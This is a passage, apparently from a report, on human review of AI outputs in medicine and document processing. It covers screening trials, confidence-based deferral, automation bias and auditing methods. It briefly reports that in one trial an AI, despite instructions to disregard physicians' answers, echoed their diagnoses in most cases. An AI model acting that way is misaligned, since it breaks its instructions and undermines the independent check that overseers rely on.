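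In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the figures for workload and cancers detected.

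| | PRAIM (Germany) | MASAI (Sweden) |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 461,818 | 105,934 |
| Assignment | Radiologists chose when to use the AI | Random |
| Radiologists per mammogram with AI | Two | One or two |
| Reading workload | 56.7% fewer examinations, in a simulation | 44% lower |
| Cancers detected | 17.6% more | 29% more |
| Cancers found between screenings | Left to later follow-up | 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI, 1.76 without |

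Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screenings, are the closest measure of what screening missed. In MASAI, their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's aim of showing that the rate was not more than 20% higher, but did not establish the reduction in AusDoc's headline. With AI, radiologists did 44% less reading with no sign of more missed cancers, and screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without AI. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The AI also helped radiologists detect suspicious findings, so routing alone may not explain the better detection.

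In PRAIM, the safety net showed an alert in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about one cancer for every 11 alerts, which is often enough to justify a second look. The radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations in the AI group that the AI had tagged as normal.

Those 20 cancers matter if radiologists stop reading the normal-tagged mammograms. Eisemann and colleagues simulated this policy, and the detection rate was still 16.7% higher than without AI. Radiologists already read these examinations quickly, averaging 39 seconds on each, compared with 67 seconds on the others. At those speeds, skipping them would save about 43% of reading time, although they make up 56.7% of examinations.

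The simulation can count only the cancers that radiologists found. They found 25 among 107,164 normal-tagged examinations in the control group, where neither radiologist had used the AI viewer. That is nearly twice the rate in the AI group. The difference may be due to chance, to how radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI, or to the "normal" tag leading radiologists in the AI group to look less carefully. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted their main results for radiologists' choices, but such adjustments are less reliable than random assignment.

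Every mammogram in both studies was read by at least one radiologist, so the studies support using AI to decide how much attention a case gets from qualified people. The evidence for letting AI clear cases alone is much more limited.

### Abstention on chest X-rays

In *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025) tested a model that can decline to judge unclear chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each of four findings: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, fluid in the lungs, and consolidation, where fluid or tissue fills the air spaces. Probabilities closer to 50% indicate more uncertainty. The researchers set the uncertainty thresholds for deferral using labelled images reserved for this purpose.

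In early results across three public image collections, AUROC improved for eight of the 12 combinations of collection and finding and fell for the other four. For consolidation in the NIH collection, the model deferred 43% of cases and its AUROC on the rest fell from 0.733 to 0.680.

A later version did better. *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms (R3)* (ApartsinProjects, 2026) reports gains of 0.04 to 0.09 in balanced accuracy on the NIH images when the model classified 70% of cases. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on patients with a finding and its accuracy on patients without it. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports gains of 0.07 to 0.09 for the published version, which cut the balanced error rate by 25% to 36%.

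These figures cover only the accepted 70% of images. No radiologists took part, so the other 30% never got a human answer, and the results don't measure how accurate the whole system would be. If radiologists also found the unclear images hard to read, they would make many of the errors instead of the model.

### Confident errors that never reach the reviewer

A system that sends only its low-confidence cases to a person will let its high-confidence errors through. This is especially likely with rare conditions, because a model can do well on average by confidently ruling them out for nearly everyone. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a condition, and the model rules it out with high confidence for 900 patients and defers the other 100. If 12 of the 20 are among those 900, the error rate for the 900 is only 1.3%, but the system has missed 60% of the patients with the condition, and no reviewer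 will see their cases.

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that predict 25 conditions in intensive care patients from health records and chest X-rays. One model had an average AUROC of 0.739 when it decided every case, but 0.705 when averaged over different levels of coverage (the share of cases it decided), so deferring the uncertain cases worsened the results on the rest. The model often assigned low confidence to correct predictions and high confidence to wrong ones, particularly for less common conditions.

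Its overall calibration error was low and did not reveal this. Temperature scaling left the 0.705 unchanged. Training the model to give more weight to patients with the rarer conditions raised it to 0.764 but more than doubled the overall calibration error. A team that chose between these models by overall calibration would have picked the wrong one.

Accuracy can hide the same problem. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a model classified images of the digestive tract at a different resolution from its training images. When it kept only the quarter of cases on which it was most confident, its accuracy rose from 68.3% to 85.2%. Most of that improvement came from recognising normal images, and the model still missed 39% of the abnormal images it kept.

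For a rare but serious condition, a rule based on costs can defer cases that a general confidence threshold would accept. Suppose a model gives a patient a 1% chance of having the condition. It is 99% confident that the patient doesn't have it, so most confidence thresholds would accept the answer. Suppose also that a missed case costs 1,000 euros, a review costs 5 euros, and reviewers miss a fifth of the patients who have the condition. Accepting the answer then has an expected cost of 10 euros. Ignoring false alarms, deferring has an expected cost of 7 euros, made up of 5 euros for the review and 2 euros for the 0.2% chance that the patient has the condition and the reviewer misses it. The system should therefore defer.

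This works only if the 1% is accurate. If the model gives a sick patient a 0.01% chance of having the condition, no sensible threshold will send that patient to a reviewer. To catch such cases, the system needs a trigger that doesn't depend on the model's confidence, such as a second reading or a laboratory result that conflicts with the model's answer.

### More deferrals than reviewers can handle

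Even with a fixed threshold, the number of cases sent to reviewers can change from day to day. Suppose reviewers have six hours a day and need a minute per case, so they can handle 360. The system normally defers 300 cases a day, but when a new supplier's forms arrive it defers 500. If the reviewers rush through all 500, they have 43 seconds for each and will probably make more mistakes. If they stop after 360, someone has to decide what happens to the other 140.

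The worst solution is to accept those 140 without a note, because the system identified them as doubtful and they would then look exactly like the answers that passed. It would be better to hold them until the next day or mark them as unreviewed where users can see it.

*Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction*, a study of students at risk of withdrawing from courses, contrasts a confidence threshold with a system that always flags a fixed share of students, starting with those at highest risk. Flagging a fixed share makes the workload predictable. But when more cases than usual need review, the system misses some that a threshold would have sent to a person, and when fewer do, it sends reviewers cases that hardly need them. A team can combine the two methods by setting a threshold, ranking the cases it selects for review and recording how many go unreviewed.

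Thresholds can also go out of date. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes an evaluation of Google's mammography system in the British health service. The researchers first tested it on 115,973 past mammograms, then ran it at 12 sites without letting it influence care. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the threshold needed recalibrating. Before patients depend on the system, a trial run like this lets a team find out how many cases people will have to review.

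### Routing by stakes, case type and field

When reviewers are short of time, they should start with the cases where an hour of their work prevents the most harm. The expected saving from a review is (p − q) × E, before paying for the reviewer's time. Dividing it by the length of the review allows a comparison between cases:

| Case | System wrong | Reviewer wrong | Cost of an error (euros) | Review time | Saving per minute (euros) |
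|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Barely legible note | 60% | 55% | 1,000 | 10 minutes | 5 |
| Small invoice | 20% | 2% | 50 | 1 minute | 9 |
| Large invoice | 3% | 1% | 10,000 | 5 minutes | 40 |

A queue sorted by confidence would start with the note, which the reviewer can do little about, and end with the large invoice, where a review is most useful. But high stakes alone don't justify a review. The threshold never falls below q, however serious an error would be, so sending a critical case to someone who is more likely to get it wrong than the system is increases the risk. Such a case may need a better-qualified reviewer or more evidence.

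Sorting cases by type, such as handwritten or typed, needs no confidence scores. Type can also indicate where people have an advantage. In Xu and colleagues' study, people did well on simple factual questions that they could look up directly, while the AI was better at searches that required several steps. On the 20 factual search questions in the low-confidence test subset, people were right 45% of the time and the AI 30%. That is too few questions to settle this, but it suggests that task type could be useful alongside confidence.

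Document software can apply the same rules to individual fields. If each of a form's 50 fields has an independent 5% chance of being flagged, 92% of forms will contain at least one flagged field. Sending a reviewer only the flagged fields, instead of every form that contains one, would reduce the share of fields sent from 92% to 5% on average.

*From extraction to action* (Filcik, 2026) describes Microsoft's Content Understanding, a service that extracts values from documents. A separate model, trained for the purpose, gives each field a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software links each value to its place on the page. An insurance company used the scores and links to choose which values to review, and cut its review work by nearly 50% compared with earlier systems. This is the vendor's own figure for one unnamed customer. Less reviewing is an improvement only if the missed-error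 rate doesn't rise, which a team can check by reviewing some of the fields that the software accepted.

Sending individual fields to a reviewer works badly when one error affects several fields. If a model reads a table one row too low, it may flag only a smudged price when every value in the row is wrong. A reviewer who sees only a cropped image of that price can correct it and still approve the wrong row. Checking the whole row takes a few seconds longer, but it gives the reviewer a chance to notice the mistake.

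## What does the reviewer need in order to overrule the system?

Deferring a case to a person prevents an error only if that person changes the system's answer. A reviewer who sees the answer first may go along with it. This *automation bias* leads to errors of commission, where the reviewer acts on wrong advice (for instance, by approving a misread dose), and errors of omission, where the reviewer overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it.

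*Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

On errors of omission, *Augmentation or erosion?* (José Daniel Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers each read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. The readers found a median of 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when working without its prompts, but only 39% when working with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked less often and for less time when the AI had missed the cancer. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may be different in ordinary screening. Still,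 the result suggests that if a design marks a few doubtful fields and leaves the rest of the page plain, reviewers may overlook errors in the unmarked fields.

### How far do radiologists follow a wrong suggestion?

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram was shown with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

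| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares correct suggestions with wrong ones, so some of the gap may be there because the correct suggestions helped.

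The size of the effect in a real clinic is uncertain. The researchers chose the suggestions themselves instead of using an AI system, and 30% of the suggestions were wrong, which is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. No patient's treatment depended on the ratings. Radiologists might be more careful when a patient's health is at stake, or less careful with a system that is almost always right.

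The middle column also contains errors. Suppose the very experienced radiologists behaved the same way with a system that was right 99% of the time. They would correct nearly half of its errors but wrongly rate 17.7% of the cases it had got right, so final accuracy would be about 82%. BI-RADS ratings depend partly on judgement, and many of the differences may be harmless. But a reviewer who overrules a good system too readily can do more damage than one who never overrules it.

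People also defer to other people. Sánchez's review cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Reminding reviewers that advice comes from a machine is therefore unlikely to be enough to stop them from deferring to it.

### Doctors with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

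Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received faulty recommendations in half of the cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the groups did equally well on the other cases, the gap on the affected cases was about 28 points.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT. Because all of them had received the training, the trial shows that training did not prevent the problem, but it can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The trial also had no group working without AI.

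Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested a tool that underlines possible signs of autism in a child's medical record and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians each judged four real cases, two of them with the tool. The number of correct decisions with the tool was:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Still in medical training | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 |
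| Training completed | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 |

The large difference between 0% and 67% comes from only ten decisions. The fully trained clinicians may have been better at resisting wrong suggestions and slightly worse at using right ones.

The clinicians' confidence would not have helped anyone find the errors. It averaged 1.40 on a scale from 0 to 2 when the tool was wrong and 1.31 when it was right. Showing the tool's evidence didn't help much either. Underlining shows a reviewer the signs the tool found, but doesn't draw attention to any it missed.

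### Experts who were rarely misled

The results were much better in *AI, Take the Wheel*, a study of a trivia tournament. Its 23 experienced players formed teams that chose their AI teammates from 16 systems. On bonus questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw the answers of two AI systems, with explanations and confidence scores, and made a final choice. Teams failed to use correct advice in 3.9% of cases where their own answer was wrong. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7% of cases where an AI could have misled them. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for their first answers and 59.4% for a randomly chosen AI teammate.

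The 1.7% counts only correct answers that teams gave up, so it leaves out an important group of errors. In about half of all cases, the team had no answer of its own or had little confidence in it. Teams then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was wrong in roughly a quarter of these cases. On those figures, teams without a firm answer accepted a wrong one in about 13% of all cases. This was not necessarily poor judgement, because they often had nothing better to offer. But an organisation that counted wrong outputs after review would have to include all of these errors.

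Agreement strongly influenced the teams. When both AI systems gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answer more than 10% of the time. When a team was wrong and one AI system agreed with it, the team failed to take the other's correct advice 64.5% of the time. Shared errors can therefore mislead a human reviewer as well as a program that compares readings.

Several differences might explain why these players resisted bad advice better than the radiologists. The players committed to an answer first, found out how their AI teammates had performed, and had seen those teammates fail, whereas the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

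Qualified people can also underuse good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave physicians complex written cases in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). According to Sánchez's review, the 50 participants had a median score of 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why physicians with access scored lower than GPT-4 alone. They may have asked poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

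Evidence from real consultations is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which is evidence against doctors copying the chatbot's output wholesale. The comparison doesn't show whether the doctors noticed the chatbot's mistakes.

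### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One way to protect a reviewer's judgement is to have the reviewer record an answer before the software reveals the AI's. Any difference then prompts a closer look. This is double entry with a person as one of the readers. Germany's PRAIM screening study used a similar order for its most suspicious mammograms.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians do better when they see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other answered first and could then revise. The second group averaged 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% after, while the group that saw it first averaged 85%. The three-point difference could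 easily be chance, and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

This apparent evidence against judging first leaves open whether the practice helps physicians reject wrong advice, because the trial did not test that. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored nearly 90%. When advice is that good, people who follow it more closely will usually do better.

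In the trial, the physician's answers also influenced the AI. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the AI, working alone, listed all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of them. When it had already received the physician's answers, it did so in 48%, even though its instructions were to disregard them. The software should get an independent opinion by running the AI on the original material alone, and should hide the result until the reviewer has answered.

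Among physicians who followed the instructions, judging first added about a minute and a half to cases that otherwise took ten and a half minutes. That is a small delay for a difficult diagnosis. But judging first on 10,000 typed values would mean having a person enter all of them, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

### Steps that make reviewers think

Asking for a judgement first is one form of *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts quick acceptance so that people think analytically. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include using checklists, pausing before a diagnosis and requiring doctors to consider an alternative before accepting the first explanation.

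*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that such steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. However, the better people performed with a system, the less they tended to like and trust it. The steps were most helpful to people who scored high on "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. A reviewer inclined to skim may therefore gain less from them.

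Interrupting people too often can slow them down and worsen their performance. A reviewer who has to write a reason for approving each of 500 values will soon write "looks fine" for most of them. Cognitive forcing is probably best kept for cases where an error would be serious or some signal suggests there is one.

A warning about the particular case may work with less effort. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

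This is some of the best evidence that a warning can help qualified people overrule an AI, but the benefit may be smaller in practice. Qazi and colleagues planted the errors, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. Those models are more likely to share mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself, and the light would then be green despite the error. We also can't tell from the trial how much of the effect came from the traffic light and how much from the benchmark figure.

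### Time, expertise and the original material

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewers need enough time, and that productivity targets undermine oversight when they reward quick acceptance. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. The physicians in Pakistan were still misled by faulty advice even though they had more than 12 minutes per case, so time alone isn't enough.

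Reviewers need time to overrule the system, and it is easy to schedule too little because rejecting an answer usually takes longer than accepting one. Suppose a reviewer has seven hours for 100 cases, and needs three minutes to accept an answer and 15 to reject and replace it. The work takes six hours if the reviewer rejects five answers and eight hours if they reject 15. A schedule that works on an ordinary day will therefore put the most pressure on the reviewer to accept answers on the day the system performs worst.

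The reviewer needs expertise in the specific task. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents on written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimates were misleading, the share of correct recommendations by early-stage residents fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. Advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, stayed at about 90%.

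The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study were far more vulnerable than these advanced residents. One likely reason is that the residents' task made the errors easier to see. The written cases spelled out the findings, and the misleading estimates differed from the appropriate ones by a median of 41 percentage points. Advanced residents typically rated their confidence in the misleading estimates at 1 out of 5. Expertise helps most when the material visibly contradicts the AI, and less when the error is subtle.

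Seeing outcomes may not correct a reviewer's trust either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 doctors decided whether to give a drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

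The doctors learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. Even so, they treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and at the end they rated the drug as more effective in the first group. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would recover simply because more of the first group got the drug, so the doctors' own decisions made the labels look right. To discover the error, they would have had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. An organisation that gives its reviewers feedback should make that kind of comparison for them.

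Reviewers also need the material the AI worked from. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI stated that a patient had a fever. One physician saw a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C) in the case description and pointed out that this was not a fever. The family doctor who received Rebecca Green's letter had no transcript of her consultation, so could not have checked the letter in this way.

The radiologists in the mammography experiment had the images in front of them, so access to the material doesn't guarantee that people will use it well. Sánchez's review suggests that AI assistance works better when people can check its output easily, such as by looking at a marked spot on a scan. Checking a complete diagnosis may take nearly as much reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the difference between the successful screening trials and Goh and colleagues'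 result.

### Freedom to reject an answer

A reviewer may recognise an error and still approve it if rejecting it is risky. Suppose a clerk expects only one unit of blame for accepting a wrong answer, because the system made the mistake, but four units for rejecting a right one. If the chance that the system is wrong is p, the clerk's expected blame is p for accepting and 4 × (1 − p) for rejecting. Rejecting is safer for the clerk only when p is above 80%, even though it might be worthwhile for the customer or patient at 5%.

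Sánchez's review explains that doctors may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, and for ignoring available information if they reject a correct one. The review cites a September 2026 opinion article by Daniel Sokol, who reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

Sokol recommends that doctors record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and that their reason be something other than that the system produced it. This makes a justified rejection easier to defend. But if the software requires a reason only for rejections, accepting takes less effort. A designer could ask for a short reason for either choice in the most serious cases.

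Reviewers can be protected from penalties and still be responsible for their decisions. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports Dratsch's view that automation bias can decrease when users feel accountable for their own decisions. An organisation can provide both protection and accountability by judging whether each decision, including a decision to accept the system's answer, was reasonable on the evidence available. A rule that counts only overturned answers would penalise the reviewer who checks most carefully.

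### Practice without the AI

Reviewers may become less able to work without the system through lack of practice. Sánchez's review describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of colonoscopies without AI. In the three months afterwards, the rate in procedures without AI was 22.4%.

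The six-point fall is large enough to matter to patients, but it may have causes other than lost skill. The study was not randomised, and the patients or working conditions may have changed between the two periods. The study also doesn't show whether the decline lasted. In a separate randomised trial, AI assistance raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, so giving up the AI to preserve skill would mean losing that improvement.

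A sensible compromise is to have reviewers do some cases without AI and compare their results with an earlier baseline. Nobody yet knows how many cases they would need to do, or how often. That probably depends on the work, since a clerk can relearn how to read an invoice much faster than a doctor can relearn to spot a small growth during a live procedure.

### Can the law require effective oversight?

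Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. It explicitly mentions automation bias and requires that overseers be able to disregard or override the output. As of December 2026, this duty does not yet apply, because in July the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety laws, including most medical devices that use AI.

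Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, argues against relying on such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argues that people are largely unable to do the oversight these policies expect. The policies can then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the human reviewer instead of fixing or abandoning the algorithm. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on it.

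The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The false diabetes diagnosis in London fits this pattern only in part. The health service's explanation of an AI tool's error centred on a distracted member of staff, but that person had noticed the mistake and could have corrected it.

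An individual reviewer cannot detect some failures. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. According to Sánchez's review, clinicians had not recognised how poorly it performed, partly because they see alerts one patient at a time. Greater vigilance would not have given them the model's error rates across the whole hospital.

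Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight can easily fail and create an illusion of control, but they argue that organisations can design it properly. They divide the work into layers, so that a radiologist might correct individual reports, a developer might look for patterns across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer might order changes to the system. Each person needs information that reveals the relevant errors, the ability to interpret it, and the authority and means to act. Dealing with the sepsis model's failures would have been the job of the people who see results from many patients.

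They turned these requirements into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, filling in the template showed that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave the work to the other. It is useful to find such a gap before deployment, but the exercise tested whether people could describe their oversight with the template, not whether they caught more errors afterwards.

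So the reply to Green's claim that oversight can't work holds only in principle. Evidence that oversight works for a particular system has to come from the people who will review it, working with their usual time, information and incentives. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe, and an organisation can fail to meet that standard. If reviewers approve most of the errors a tester plants among their cases, their signatures are not a safeguard, and the organisation has to improve the system, change the review or stop using the system for that task.

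## How can an organisation tell whether its safeguards work?

The number of errors reviewers correct doesn't show how many they miss. Suppose reviewers at a clinic correct 80 errors in a month's AI-written letters. If the letters contained 800 errors, the reviewers missed 720. A fall from 80 corrections to 40 could mean either that the system has improved or that the reviewers have become less careful.

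As with the AI scribes in Ontario, complaints and incident reports can't fill this gap. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators advise against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

To estimate the missed-error rate (the share of accepted outputs that are wrong), the organisation has to recheck accepted outputs, and it should choose them at random. Auditors who pick suspicious-looking files will probably overestimate the rate, and those who pick files that are easy to check will probably underestimate it. Auditors should also work out each answer from the original material before they see the accepted one, because automation bias can affect them too.

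### What a clean sample can show

*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors and moves low-risk patients with a suspected heart attack to ordinary beds. None of the first 100 patients moved comes to harm. The risk is evidently low, but 100 patients are too few to show that it is zero.

If each case has a probability p of being wrong, the chance that n random cases are all right is (1 − p)^n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) sets this chance equal to 0.05 to get a 95% upper confidence limit for p when all n cases are right, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When n is above about 30, the limit is close to 3/n, so statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues,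 1995) recommends that surgeons remember the rule whenever somebody reports a complication rate of zero.

| Random cases checked, all correct | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A sample of 300 cases with no errors supports the claim that the error rate is below 1%, and supporting "below 0.1%" takes 3,000 such cases. If the rate were 1% or more, a sample of 300 would contain no errors at most about 5% of the time. These percentages are upper bounds, and the actual error rate may be much lower.

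One error among the 300 raises the bound to 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. An organisation that wants to allow for one error and still claim an error rate below 1% should plan to check 473 cases. It should not keep repeating the audit until it gets a sample with no errors, because even with a true error rate of 1%, a team that checks 300 new cases every month has a 45% chance of at least one error-free month in a year.

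A clean result also depends on how well the auditors detect errors. When a study reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If auditors notice only half of the errors in the cases they check, finding none in 300 cases supports an error rate below 2%, not below 1%.

The rule applies separately to each type of case. In the earlier example, one value in ten was handwritten, so a random sample of 300 would include only about 30 handwritten values. Even if all 30 were right, the error rate for handwritten values could still be as high as 10%. To support "below 1%" for handwriting, the team has to check 300 handwritten values.

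### Looking for rare, severe errors

Random samples are poor at finding rare errors. If one letter in 10,000 contains a potentially fatal dose, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including such a letter. To support a claim that the rate is below one in 10,000, the clinic would need to check about 30,000 letters and find no such error.

It can look for these errors more efficiently with a targeted sample. For instance, it could check every letter with an unusually high dose or a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy. It needs to treat the results separately because the chosen letters are not typical. Suppose 500 of 10,000 letters are high-risk. Auditors check 300 of these and find six errors, then check 300 of the other 9,500 and find none. Combining the samples gives an error rate of 1%. But the high-risk letters, which had an error rate of 2% in the sample, make up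 only 5% of the total, so the best estimate for all letters is 5% of 2%, or 0.1%.

Testers can also try to make the system fail, which can reveal weaknesses that incident reports do not. The company Doctronic has an AI that renews existing prescriptions in Utah. About three months after the system launched, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but outside testers who deliberately misused the system had found potential vulnerabilities. The state considered harm to typical users unlikely because of the system's other safeguards, and a practitioner still had to authorise every request.

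Targeted tests find only the kinds of error somebody thought to look for, so the clinic still needs the random sample to find the others.

### Running the system without using its answers

In a *silent trial*, the system works on live cases, but the people making the decisions don't see its output. This lets the organisation measure how well the system performs on current cases before anyone relies on it. The British trial run of Google's mammography system was a silent trial.

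*Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* (Nord-Bronzyk, Savulescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for emergency triage in Singapore, where nurses sort patients into four levels of urgency. A machine learning tool called the Score for Emergency Risk Prediction (SERP) estimates each patient's risk of dying. When researchers tested it on past records of 42,676 patients at Singapore General Hospital, it predicted deaths within 30 days better than the nurses' scale did.

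A tool that does well on old records may still fail in a busy emergency department, so the SERP team proposed a trial in two stages. For the first six months, SERP would score new patients without showing nurses the score, and nurses would use their usual scale. If SERP did as well as it had on the old records, nurses would then see the score. They would be advised to move a patient up one level of urgency if the score was at least 26 out of 59 and down one if it was lower, but they would make the final decision. The proposal provides no evidence yet about how SERP performs on live cases.

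Hiding the score makes the results easier to interpret. If a nurse sees a high score and gets the patient treated sooner, the warning may save the patient's life and then look like a false alarm. A silent trial removes the tool's effect on the outcome, but not the effect of ordinary care. Nurses will still get prompt treatment for patients they recognise as seriously ill, and some of those patients will survive despite a high score.

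A silent trial also can't show how people will react to the system. Nurses might ignore a correct score or follow a wrong one, so the hospital needs to keep measuring after they start seeing the scores.

For invoices, a silent trial is simpler because the right answer doesn't depend on what anybody does with it. Clerks keep typing in the invoices while the AI reads the same ones in the background. Somebody then checks every difference against the original invoice, along with a random sample of the matches to find errors that the clerk and the AI both made.

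### Planting errors to test reviewers

Real bombs are so rare that an airport baggage screener may never see one, so managers can't rely on them to measure how well screeners detect threats. Errors in very accurate AI systems are also rare, which makes their reviewers hard to assess for the same reason. Airports use *threat image projection*, in which software occasionally inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into an X-ray of a passenger's bag. After the screener decides whether to stop the bag, a message reveals that the threat was artificial, and the software records whether the screener found it.

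The best evidence on how rarity affects detection comes from experiments on similar tasks, not from airports' records. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

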